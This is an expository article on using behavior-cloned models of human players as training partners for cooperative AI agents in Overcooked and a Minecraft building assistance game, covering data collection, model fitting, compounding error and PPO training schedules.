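# Behavior-cloned human models as training partners for assistive agents

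## Why agents are trained with imitations of human players

A behavior-cloned human model, or clone, is a neural network trained on recordings of people doing a task to predict a person's next action. Researchers use clones in place of people to train software agents that will later work with a human partner. The agent practises with the clone in simulation for millions of steps and meets real people only afterwards. The main test cases are games, where the score is exact and simulation takes little compute. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a cooperative cooking game, and its clone-trained agents scored higher overall with real people than agents trained with copies of themselves. The most important practical questions are how much a cloned partner improves performance with real people and how much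 of what the agent learns fits only the clone's mistakes.

### Policies, rewards and partners

At each step of a game, an agent observes a state s, such as the position of everything in a kitchen, and picks an action a. Its policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error to increase the expected return. Many of the experiments with clones use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly collects a batch of play with the current policy and then adjusts the policy by a limited amount.

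With two players, the return depends on both policies. Let J(π_H, π_R) be the expected return when the human follows π_H and the agent follows π_R. In a common-payoff game, both players receive the same reward, so J is the same for both. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response to π_H is a policy π_R that maximizes J(π_H, π_R) while π_H stays fixed.

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself as the other players. The method needs no human data, and the copies improve as the agent does. It has produced programs that play chess and Go far above human level.

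### Two small games

Such programs never play humans in training. Human play differs from the play they were trained on, so they face a distribution shift when they play a person, but they still win. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small game trees. In each, the AI moves left or right, and then the person does.

In the competitive tree, the AI tries to get a high number and the person tries to get a low one. The AI assumes that the person will always pick the branch that is worst for the AI. On that assumption, going right is worth 3, which is more than going left, so the AI goes right. If the person then mistakenly picks the other branch, the AI gets 7 instead of 3.

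In the shared-payoff tree, the AI and the person both want a high number. The AI sees an 8 on the left, assumes that the person will aim for it too, and goes left. The person picks the other branch and both get 1, the worst result in the tree. The AI would have done better with a more modest plan that allowed for the mistake, but it had no reason to look for one because it assumed its partner would play perfectly.

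In a two-player zero-sum game, a minimax policy π* secures some value v against the strongest possible opponent, so its payoff u(π*, σ) against any opponent σ is at least v. In a common-payoff game, suppose (σ*, π*) is the best possible pair of policies. If the partner follows some other policy σ, the shared return J(σ, π*) is at most J(σ*, π*). A partner who departs from the plan therefore can't raise the return above what the agent planned for but may lower it, and the optimality of the pair doesn't guarantee any minimum.

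Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) state in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that well-designed self-play in two-player zero-sum games is guaranteed to converge to a minimax equilibrium, and that in a balanced game the equilibrium policy does not lose on average to anyone. The design matters because, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), naive self-play with a single network can circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. In that case, only the average of the policies over time converges.

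Bakhtin and colleagues see no guarantee that agents trained without human data will cooperate well with people, even with infinite computing power. There may be arbitrarily many workable conventions for cooperating, and people use a small subset of them. For example, two agents that learn from scratch to talk to each other will almost certainly not end up speaking English, so they would be useless even to an English speaker who makes no mistakes. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Agents trained together came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human would guess.

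Some of the best evidence comes from DORA, an earlier self-play algorithm that was applied to two versions of the strategy game Diplomacy. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player zero-sum version without any human data. In the full seven-player game, where players must also cooperate, it did well among copies of itself but poorly with human-like agents. This is what we would expect from the argument, although the two versions differ in more than the need to cooperate, and those other differences may explain part of the result.

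There are apparent counterexamples. Teams that mixed people with AI players did well in the team-based video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suggest that those teams may have succeeded because of the AI players' individual skill, with little real coordination. That is a reasonable guess, though they did not test it.

### Why a clone, and not people

An agent could learn what people do by training with them, but this would take more play than people can practically provide. Carroll and colleagues trained small populations of agents together for 5 to 11 million steps per agent, depending on the kitchen. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) trained each agent for a billion steps. Participants in that study played 300 steps a minute. At that pace, one training run would take about 280 hours of continuous play for 5 million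 steps, and more than six years for a billion. People would spend much of that time with a partner that still moves almost at random.

Agents can train much faster in a simulator than with people. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha et al., 2025) describes a simulator of the cooking game Overcooked that runs 10 million steps a minute. But a simulator has no human player, and behavior cloning is the easiest way to add an approximate one.

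Behavior cloning treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem. The data are pairs (s_i, a_i): a situation that came up in a recorded game, and the action the person took in it. The network receives the situation and outputs a probability for every possible action. Training lowers the cross entropy,

−(1/N) Σ log π(a_i | s_i),

which is the average negative log probability that the network gave to the N actions people actually took. A model that spread its bets evenly over six actions would score log 6, or about 1.79. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0. Rewards appear nowhere in the formula, so the network copies good and bad play alike.

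Carroll and colleagues recorded about 18,000 steps, or an hour, of human play per kitchen. After they fitted a clone to such recordings, the agent could practise with it for as long as they liked.

Carroll and colleagues used the clone as a training partner and trained a separate agent with reinforcement learning to find a best response to it, rather than using the clone itself as the agent. Imitation, they note, typically cannot outperform the people it copies, and a good partner often has to act differently from how the person would in its place.

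Training an agent with a clone can fail because it increases J(π̂_H, π_R), the return with the clone π̂_H, when the goal is to increase J(π_H, π_R), the return with a real person. The two returns agree only to the extent that the clone acts like the person in the situations the agent brings about, and an hour of recordings covers few of those situations.

### Overcooked-AI

Carroll and colleagues' test environment, Overcooked-AI, is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs move on a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both players a reward of 20. A player has six actions: up, down, left, right, stay, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the player is facing. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. Both players see the whole kitchen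 and know from the start that the goal is to deliver soup. Carroll and colleagues scored episodes of 400 steps. Other versions keep the same structure but change some details. For example, Strouse and colleagues' chefs cook tomatoes.

Each of the five original kitchens stresses a different part of working together. The table shows what each one requires and the scores Gessler, Ellis and colleagues reported in *OvercookedV2* (2025). They trained ten self-play agents per kitchen, scored each one playing with a copy of itself, and then paired agents from separate training runs (cross-play). The last column gives cross-play scores after the training change described below.

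| Layout | What it demands | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving in a tight shared space without colliding | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work: each player has a separate room, one better placed for filling pots and the other for delivering | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | Agreeing to circulate clockwise or anticlockwise; either works, a mixture blocks both players | 214 | 96 | 198 |
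| Forced Coordination | Passing items between sealed rooms; neither player can make and serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | Seeing that onions can go across the central counter, which beats carrying them all the way round | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In two kitchens, agents that had not trained together cooperate as well as agents that had. In the other three, the score falls by between a third and two thirds. Gessler and colleagues suspected that the score falls in the Ring because a new partner's slightly different timing or route may put an agent in a position it never saw in training, where it has not learned what to do. The failure looks like a clash of conventions, though, with one agent going clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

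To test this, they let their agents play one another, saved every tenth state from those games, and used the saved states as starting points for further self-play, over ten rounds. No agent trained with another, so no two could settle on a shared convention. Cross-play scores more than doubled in the Ring and in Counter Circuit. They conclude that most of the failure came from unfamiliar states. This is clearly right for Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank from 61 points to 8. In the Ring it shrank only from 118 to 71, so much of the gap there must be due to clashing conventions or something else.

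If agents fail with people mainly because people lead them into unusual game states, then any sufficiently varied training would help, and the hour of human recordings used to train the clone might be unnecessary. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility about their own results. The clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, and that randomness may be what helped, whether or not it resembled human play. They thought this unlikely, partly because their planning agents, which can compute a move in any state, also did badly with partners wrongly modeled as optimal.

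Later work makes the objection stronger than it was in 2019. Jha and colleagues trained self-play agents in a huge range of generated kitchens, without human data or varied partners. These agents cooperated with people better than agents trained with a population of partners. But varied environments are not always enough. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler game in which two players must meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, an agent trained by Jha and colleagues' method earned about half as much as one that had also trained with varied partners.

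Cross-play between machines is also an easier test than playing with a person. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, including the clone-trained ones. Even in Cramped Room, where the table shows almost no gap, agents stopped making progress once a human did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. Despite these weaknesses, the benchmark is widely used. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. They still report their own scores on the five original kitchens with a cloned human proxy, a second clone that stands in for people at test time.

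### Assistance games and the Minecraft builder

In Overcooked the agent has to work out how its partner will move, but never what its partner wants. An assistance game removes that convenience. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the formal definition most later work follows, and Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, use it in this form. There is a set of states, a set of actions for the human H and another for the assistant R, and a set Θ of possible goals. At the start the game draws an initial state and a goal θ from a known distribution p(s_1, θ), and only the human observes θ. At each step t both players act, both receive the reward R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ), and the state changes. The joint return is

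J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

The human's policy π_H(a | s, θ) can depend on the goal θ. The assistant's policy π_R(a | h_t) depends on the history h_t of states and actions so far, because the assistant has to infer θ from the human's past actions. Overcooked is the special case in which the set of possible goals, Θ, has only one member.

Since the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the assistant by learning, even though neither is written into the rules. In a toy example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. Suppose all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand and the true one is 0.52. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04.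 The robot concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot takes this to mean that the person values the two about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's items are worth 0.04 less than before, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

The gain depends on the robot having the right model of the person. In an assistance game, the assistant uses a human model both to predict what the partner will do next, as in Overcooked, and to draw conclusions from what the partner has already done. A clone with the wrong habits can make both the predictions and the conclusions wrong. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the best human strategy in general also depends on what the robot currently believes, since there is no point in teaching it what it already knows. Laidlaw and colleagues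 leave that belief out of π_H in their formal definition, for simplicity.

In the test environment, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, two players build a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. A player can do nothing, move in six directions, or choose a location and either break the block there or place one of a given type. This gives over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment because, for example, a player cannot break air or reach across the map. Blocks are unlimited, so the assistant cannot help just by fetching materials.

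The goal θ is a complete house, taken from a collection that people built in an earlier study, with separate houses for training and testing. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The reward for each step is the decrease in the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current structure into the goal. A correct block action therefore earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. Episodes end when the house is finished or after 1,500 steps.

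Human players see the goal as a transparent blueprint laid over the world, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what the human does with them. Some help needs hardly any knowledge of the goal, such as digging out a foundation once the human has marked its outline, while placing the final decorations needs exact knowledge. A wrong guess loses a point and has to be undone, so an assistant that cannot tell what its partner is building does best to do nothing. The assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues eventually trained, using a human model built on top of a behavior-cloned model, reduced the number of block actions real people needed to finish their houses.

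## Recording human play and fitting the clone

A clone can only copy what is in the recordings, so its quality depends on who played, with whom, and which games the researchers kept. For Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them play together on a web page. The researchers aimed for games of about 1,200 steps, three times as long as the episodes they later used to score their agents.

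They then discarded games that ended early and games that scored below a cutoff, roughly the reward one person could earn working alone.

| Kitchen | Discarded if the score was below | Games kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 15 |

At 20 points a soup, a pair in Cramped Room had to deliver at least 11 soups to stay in the data. In Forced Coordination a person working alone can't deliver anything, so the cutoff of 160 can't be based on what one person could score alone. Filtering out people who lose interest in an online task makes sense, but it also removes beginners and badly matched pairs. The clone will therefore resemble a fairly competent cook with a cooperative partner, and the agent may later meet people who are less competent or less cooperative.

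### From a kitchen to 64 numbers

Carroll and colleagues randomly split the games from each kitchen into two groups, one for the clone and one for the human proxy. They also split each game into two recordings, one per player, so every step gave two examples of a situation and the action a person took in it. That makes about 36,000 examples per kitchen, or 18,000 for each model. They trained each model on 85% of its examples and held out the other 15% to validate the fit. There were far fewer people than examples. In Forced Coordination, each model's data came from six games, and so from at most 12 players.

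The network receives each situation as 64 numbers, which encode hand-designed features. Most of them give the positions, relative to each player, of the other player and the nearest onion, dish, soup, onion dispenser, dish dispenser, serving counter and pot. The nearest pot is listed separately for each of five conditions (empty, one onion, two onions, cooking, ready). The remaining numbers give the player's own position and orientation and whether there is an empty counter next to them.

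These features were meant to help the clone generalize from little data. With relative positions, "the onion dispenser is one tile to the left" gives the same numbers wherever the player stands, so the network doesn't have to learn it again for every tile. Carroll and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning agents, which had far more data, the full kitchen as a stack of 20 grids. Different situations can produce the same 64 numbers in the clone's shorter description, because it leaves out a second dish further along the counter and everything that happened before the current step.

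The network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, six actions as output, and about 8,700 adjustable weights. Training lowered the cross entropy over 90 to 120 passes through the data, depending on the kitchen. In preliminary experiments, Carroll and colleagues found that plain behavior cloning gave better human models than generative adversarial imitation learning, which rewards a policy for behavior that a second network can't distinguish from the recordings.

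The fitted clones sometimes got stuck, for example when two of them kept walking into each other. A network without memory has no good way out of this, because it produces the same action probabilities for as long as nothing in the kitchen changes. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone take a random action after it has stayed in the same position for three or more steps. As far as they could tell, this did not significantly change the clones' behavior in any other way. But a clone would also trigger the rule by waiting beside the pot, as a person might, during the 20 steps a soup takes to cook in Overcooked.

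Carroll and colleagues fitted five models to each group of games, using different random seeds, and scored each model playing with a copy of itself. For each kitchen, they then picked one clone and one proxy by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher, to imitate the real situation, in which a clone usually plays a little worse than the people it copies. They therefore partly chose the skill gap between clone and proxy in their simulations rather than measuring it. The clone and proxy also have the same features, architecture and rule for getting unstuck, so they probably share many mistakes. Carroll and colleagues think the clone is very likely closer to the proxy than to a real person.

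In the first three kitchens of the table, most of the models scored about as well as an average person when they played with copies of themselves. They scored significantly lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where Carroll and colleagues call the clone a very poor human model. Several things may contribute. Forced Coordination had the fewest recordings, and one stalled player there stops all deliveries, so a mistake by either clone can collapse the score. In Counter Circuit, if some recorded pairs passed onions over the counter and others carried them around, a network without memory will tend to mix the two plans.

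### Recording builders in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues had even fewer participants, with five people building houses in Minecraft over 18 episodes. One of the five had never played the game. Participants built alone in half of the episodes, with instructions to work quickly and efficiently, and had help from an experienced player in the other half. The helper couldn't see the blueprint, and the two could communicate only through their actions in the game. Laidlaw and colleagues fitted one clone to the solo episodes, one to the assisted episodes and one to all 18.

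The Minecraft clone takes the whole grid as input, instead of hand-made features like those in Overcooked. For each cell, the input gives the current block, the block in the blueprint, any player standing there and the player who last changed the cell. It also includes the person's previous action. The network processes the grid in patches of 5 by 5 by 5 cells. A single such layer has 512,000 weights, nearly 60 times as many as the whole Overcooked clone.

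A network of this size could easily memorize 18 episodes, so Laidlaw and colleagues used two common techniques to prevent that. Dropout sets randomly chosen internal values to zero at each training step, here 70% of them, so that the network can't rely on any one value. Data augmentation makes new examples from old ones. Here it swaps block types at random, applying the same swap to the world, the blueprint and the recorded action. If a person placed stone where the blueprint showed stone, the network may instead train on a person placing wood where the blueprint showed wood. This should teach it to follow the blueprint rather than prefer materials that were common in a few houses.

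The network also has memory, in the form of two recurrent layers that carry information from one step to the next. In the formal definition of the assistance game, the human's action depends only on the current state s and the goal θ, so memory should be useless. But the recordings come from several people, and a player's earlier actions are evidence of what kind of player they are. Suppose there are K kinds of player and kind k follows the policy π_k. The best prediction from the history h_t is then

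π(a | h_t, θ) = Σ P(k | h_t, θ) π_k(a | s_t, θ), summed over k = 1, …, K.

Suppose half of all builders pause on 10% of their steps and the other half on 50%. If the current state doesn't reveal which kind is playing, a clone without memory can do no better than predict a 30% chance of a pause for everyone, which is wrong for both kinds. After ten steps without a pause, the builder is more than 99% likely to be the kind that pauses less, so a clone with memory can lower its prediction to about 10%. Memory also lets the clone keep to one style when it plays, instead of switching between the two. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a single recurrent model may capture differences in skill this way, but five people are too few to show how well it does so.

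### Predicting well and playing well

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the clone's predictions by fitting it to four of the five people and computing the cross entropy on the fifth person's actions, according to the instructions published with their code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*. The clone fitted to both kinds of episode predicted best, with a cross entropy of 1.89 on people who built alone and 1.99 on people who built with the helper. The clones fitted to only one kind scored between 2.06 and 2.15.

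With natural logarithms, a cross entropy of 1.89 means that the clone typically gave the person's actual next action a probability of exp(−1.89), or about 15%. Laidlaw and colleagues very likely used natural logarithms, because they built their models in PyTorch, whose *CrossEntropyLoss* function uses them. (With base-2 logarithms, the figure would be 27%.) The 15% is a geometric mean, which a few very low probabilities can greatly reduce, so the clone may have given many routine actions a much higher probability.

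How good a loss of 1.89 is depends on the number of possible actions. It would be worse than chance in Overcooked, where giving all six actions the same probability scores 1.79, but it is much better than chance in Minecraft, where giving 20,000 actions the same probability scores 9.9.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the clones with two human models that use no recordings of people. Both were trained by reinforcement learning to build houses alone, on the assumption that people choose actions to earn reward. They trained one with PPO and added an incentive to keep some randomness, as a rough model of people who usually but not always pick the best action. They trained the other with AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The table shows the scores of these models, of the best clone, and of versions of that clone that each lack one component.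 The cross entropies are for people building alone.

| Human model | Cross entropy | Typical probability of the person's action | House complete after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 1 in 205,000 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 1 in 940 | 100% | 100% |
| Best clone | 1.89 | 15% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone without memory | 2.13 | 12% | 43% | 70% |
| Clone without previous action | 2.40 | 9% | 44% | 71% |
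| Clone without augmentation | 2.41 | 9% | 35% | 62% |
| Clone without dropout | 2.56 | 8% | 30% | 49% |
| People | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The PPO model builds a house faster than people do but predicts their actions worse than uniform guessing would. It puts nearly all its probability on actions people don't take, and cross entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The best clone predicts people far better but builds much more slowly than they do. Training with the PPO model would prepare an agent for a partner who hardly needs help, while training with the clone would prepare it for one who needs more help than real people do. Laidlaw and colleagues' final human model, piKL, adds search to the clone and builds at about the human rate.

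The versions with parts removed also show that, within the same kind of model, a clone can get worse at prediction without getting worse at play. Without dropout or augmentation, the clone gets worse at both. Without the previous action as an input, the probability it typically gives the person's next move falls from 15% to 9%, but it builds just as well and is slightly ahead after five minutes (22% of the house against 17%). A likely reason is that people often repeat actions, for example by taking several steps in one direction, so the previous action is a strong clue to the next one but contains little information about what the house needs. When the clone plays by itself, the previous action is its own, and if that was a mistake, having it as an input makes the clone more likely to repeat it.

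A similar contrast between clones and models trained for reward appears in Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues used recorded games between people and AI agents to test how well various models predicted the people. Self-play agents predicted them poorly, and the clones did decently. The published cross entropies understate this gap because, to avoid numerical problems, they treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which limits the penalty for a single action to about 6.9. The limit mostly helped the self-play agents, which most often gave very low probabilities to the actions people took.

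### How small errors compound

The prediction test and the playing test can disagree because they put the clone in different situations. In the prediction test, the clone only faces situations that people's moves led to. When it plays, it has to continue from the results of its own moves. A small mistake can lead to a situation that is rare in the recordings, where its predictions are less reliable and further mistakes are more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that because of this compounding error, the guaranteed upper limit on a clone's losses grows with the square of the task's length.

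*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result for a clone that errs with probability ε in situations drawn from the expert's own play. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the clone's total penalty over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Roughly, the clone has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and a mistake can spoil up to T steps. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the extra penalty would be about Tε.

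They also give an example, due to Matti Kääriäinen, in which the growth really is quadratic while ε is small. One way to picture it is a model that has to continue the sequence A B A B and at each step has a probability ε of repeating the last letter by mistake. Everything after the mistake is out of step until a second mistake happens to correct it. The expected number of wrong letters is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

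The table gives the results for a model that errs once in a thousand steps.

| Length T | Wrong letters if mistakes didn't spread | Expected wrong letters | Upper limit T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 160 |

At 99.9% accuracy, nearly a sixth of the letters are wrong over 400 steps, the length of an Overcooked episode.

In most tasks, mistakes are easier to correct than in this case. A cook who steps the wrong way can step back and lose only two steps. Ross and colleagues show that if no mistake adds more than u to the long-run loss, the extra loss is at most uTε, which is linear in T. For this bound, ε must be the error rate in the situations that the clone itself reaches, which ordinary behavior cloning doesn't control. If the recordings never show anyone correcting a mistake, the clone has no examples from which to learn the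 correction, even when one is possible.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). Researchers fit a clone, let it play, ask the expert what they would have done in each situation the clone reached, add the answers to the data and fit again. This is practical when the expert is a computer program, but a human expert would have to answer for thousands of situations in every round. Carroll and colleagues suggest a less laborious variant for Overcooked, in which researchers periodically record people playing with the current version of the agent and refit the clone.

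More recent theory favors behavior cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that if a clone is trained with cross-entropy loss and uses the same network at every step, the amount by which it falls short of the player it copies grows only linearly with the length of the task for a given number of recordings, even if mistakes are hard to undo. They also cloned trained agents in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. The clones did no worse in longer episodes when rewards were rescaled to remove the direct effect of length.

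Much of this may not carry over to clones of people. The linear result requires a deterministic expert, who always does the same thing in the same situation. For experts whose actions vary, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Their main results also assume that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. A network that receives 64 numbers about the present moment can't represent a cook who acts on what their partner did ten steps ago.

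Laidlaw and colleagues think that compounding error explains why their clones build so slowly. The progress figures support this only in part. In the first three minutes, the best clone completes 3% of the house per minute and people complete about 8%. Between the fifth and the tenth minute, the clone completes almost 5% per minute and people a little under 8%. If the clone's errors compounded gradually, it should fall further behind people's pace as the episode goes on, but it is closer to that pace later than at the start. Either it drifts into unfamiliar situations within the first few minutes, or it is slow for some other reason. For example, it may waste time on improbable actions, because it samples its actions from its predicted probabilities and many actions have a small probability.

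### Checks before using a clone

Some faults in a clone take much less work to find before an agent trains with it. The prediction test should use people whose play was not in the training data, as was done in Minecraft. Neighboring steps of one game are so similar that a test on randomly chosen steps can make a clone look better than it is. It also helps to compare the clone with a trivial rule, such as predicting that the person will repeat their last action. If there are only a handful of people, the clone's score on each person should be checked separately, because an average over five can hide one person whom the clone can't predict at all.

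Researchers should also have the clone play whole episodes, in every kitchen or in many different houses, and compare its progress with people's at several points. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, this test exposed the weak clones before any agent had trained with them. If the clone has a hand-written rule for getting unstuck, it is worth counting how often the rule takes effect and watching what happens without it. If researchers choose one clone out of several, they can use the others later to check whether an agent does well only with the chosen one.

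Testing whether the clone can predict people who are playing with an AI is the most informative check and the hardest to do in advance. Carroll and colleagues fitted their clones to games between pairs of people, and even the assisted episodes in Minecraft had a human helper. In training, the clone's partner is an agent that at first moves almost at random and may later do things that no person in the recordings did. A few games between people and an early version of the agent would show how accurate the clone's predictions remain. Carroll and colleagues had such games from their user study, and they report that the clone predicted real people much less well than it predicted the proxy.

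## Training an agent with the clone held fixed

After fitting a clone, Carroll and colleagues froze its weights while they trained the agent. With one player fixed, a two-player game becomes a one-player problem, which standard reinforcement learning can handle without methods designed for teamwork.

### The clone as part of the environment

The rules of a two-player game define a transition function T(s' | s, a_R, a_H). This is the probability that the next state is s' if the agent takes action a_R and the human takes action a_H in state s. The agent has to choose a_R before it knows a_H. If the clone chooses a_H with probability π̂_H(a_H | s), the agent in effect faces the transition function

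T'(s' | s, a_R) = Σ π̂_H(a_H | s) T(s' | s, a_R, a_H), summed over the human's actions a_H.

The expected reward is an average of the same kind:

R'(s, a_R) = Σ π̂_H(a_H | s) R(s, a_R, a_H).

T' and R' do not take the human's action as an input, so they define a Markov decision process, the standard one-player problem in reinforcement learning. The optimal policy for this process is a best response to the clone.

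Suppose the agent is carrying a finished soup in Overcooked. A free floor tile is to its right, and the serving counter is beyond that tile. The clone stands just below the free tile, facing it. The agent tries to move right. If both chefs try to enter the same tile, neither moves. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Clone's action | Probability | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.50 | Both try to enter the free tile, and neither moves |
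| Stay | 0.20 | The agent is on the tile, and the clone is where it was |
| Interact | 0.10 | The same as for "stay", because there is nothing on the tile to interact with |
| Left | 0.10 | The agent is on the tile, and the clone is one step to the left |
| Right | 0.05 | The agent is on the tile, and the clone is one step to the right |
| Down | 0.05 | The agent is on the tile, and the clone is one step down |

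Overcooked's rules are deterministic, so T is always 0 or 1. Two of the clone's actions lead to the state in which the agent is on the tile and the clone hasn't moved. The other four contribute 0, so the probability of that state is 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.30. Over all the clone's actions, the agent has a 50% chance of reaching the tile. R' is 0 for this step because the agent can't deliver the soup before the next step.

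After a collision the agent faces the same choice again, so if it keeps moving right it needs 1/0.5 = 2 steps on average to get through. If a detour to the counter would take four steps, the best response to this clone is to push ahead. But with a real person who heads for the tile 80% of the time, pushing ahead would take 1/0.2 = 5 steps on average, so the detour would be better. The agent can't discover this in training because the clone chooses all its partner's actions. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper compared training with the wrong kind of partner to having the wrong transition function.

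Nobody has to compute these sums in practice, because at each step the simulator draws an action from the clone's probabilities and applies it together with the agent's action. Over many steps, the next states occur as often as T' implies.

The reduction depends on the partner's policy staying fixed. If the partner were also learning, T' would change during training, and a policy that had been good might no longer be. The partner's action must also depend only on what the agent can see. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) describes the more general case, where the other players' policies can depend on the history of the game. The agent's problem is then partially observable. The same is true if the partner knows a goal that the agent doesn't, as in the Minecraft game.

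The Overcooked clones nearly meet the second condition, but their rule for getting unstuck violates it. If the rule's random actions are equally likely, the agent's chance of getting through in the example rises from 1 in 2 to 5 in 6 once the clone has been stuck for three steps, even though the kitchen looks the same. The 2019 agents had no memory, so they could not count collisions. Knott and colleagues later gave their agents recurrent networks, mainly so that an agent could work out during a game what type of partner it had.

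### PPO and bonuses that fade out

Carroll and colleagues trained their agents with PPO. The agent's network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the return from the current state. After a batch of play, the algorithm computes an advantage A for each action the agent took, which measures how much better the outcome was than the network's estimate. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

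A single batch is a noisy guide, so PPO limits how far the policy can profitably move. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the agent collected the batch. PPO maximizes the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where clip replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Carroll and colleagues set ε to 0.05. If an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.40, there is nothing to gain from raising it above 0.42 until the agent has collected new play. Each batch contained 12,000 steps, equal to one 400-step game in each of the 30 kitchens they simulated in parallel. They also rewarded some randomness in the policy to keep the agent exploring.

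Overcooked is hard for an untrained agent because it rewards only delivered soups, and an agent that moves at random rarely delivers one. In *BCR-DRL*, Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024) name such sparse rewards and the unpredictability of human behavior as two critical challenges in training agents to work with people.

Carroll and colleagues therefore added small bonuses, known as shaped rewards, for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup is cooking, and picking up a soup with a dish. The bonuses shrink linearly to zero during training. After n steps, the reward is

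20 × (soups delivered) + max(0, 1 − n/N) × (bonuses),

where N is the step at which the bonuses end. In Cramped Room, N is 1 million. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses a bonus of 3 per onion. With that value, an onion would be worth 3 at the start, 1.5 after 500,000 steps and nothing after a million. If the bonuses were permanent, the onions for one soup would bring in 9 points even if nobody ever served it, and the agent might learn to put too much effort into filling pots.

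### Why the agent first plays with itself

The simplest procedure would be to pair an untrained agent with the clone from the first step. Carroll and colleagues found that this failed in most kitchens when the clone was competent. The agents settled into a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. They let the clone earn the reward alone and never learned to play well.

Because the reward is shared, the agent gets 20 points for each soup the clone delivers, whatever the agent was doing at the time. An untrained agent mostly gets in the clone's way, so the easiest improvement is probably to stand aside. Learning to cook from there requires a long series of correct actions, and clumsy attempts would block the clone again and lower the score.

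The recordings of human play give a rough estimate of how much an idle agent could earn. The cutoff for keeping a Cramped Room game was about 73 points per 400 steps, roughly what one person could earn alone. If the clone played as well as that person, an agent that did nothing would receive the reward for three or four soups per episode.

Self-play removes this free income. The partner is as unskilled as the agent, so neither earns anything from deliveries until they learn to cook. Carroll and colleagues therefore started with pure self-play and then gradually replaced the copy with the clone. If the shift runs from step n₀ to step n₁, the share of self-play at step n in between is

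(n₁ − n) / (n₁ − n₀).

In Cramped Room, the agent began shifting to games with the clone at 500,000 steps. It played half its games with the clone at 1.75 million steps and all of them from 3 million on. The table gives the schedule for each kitchen, in millions of steps.

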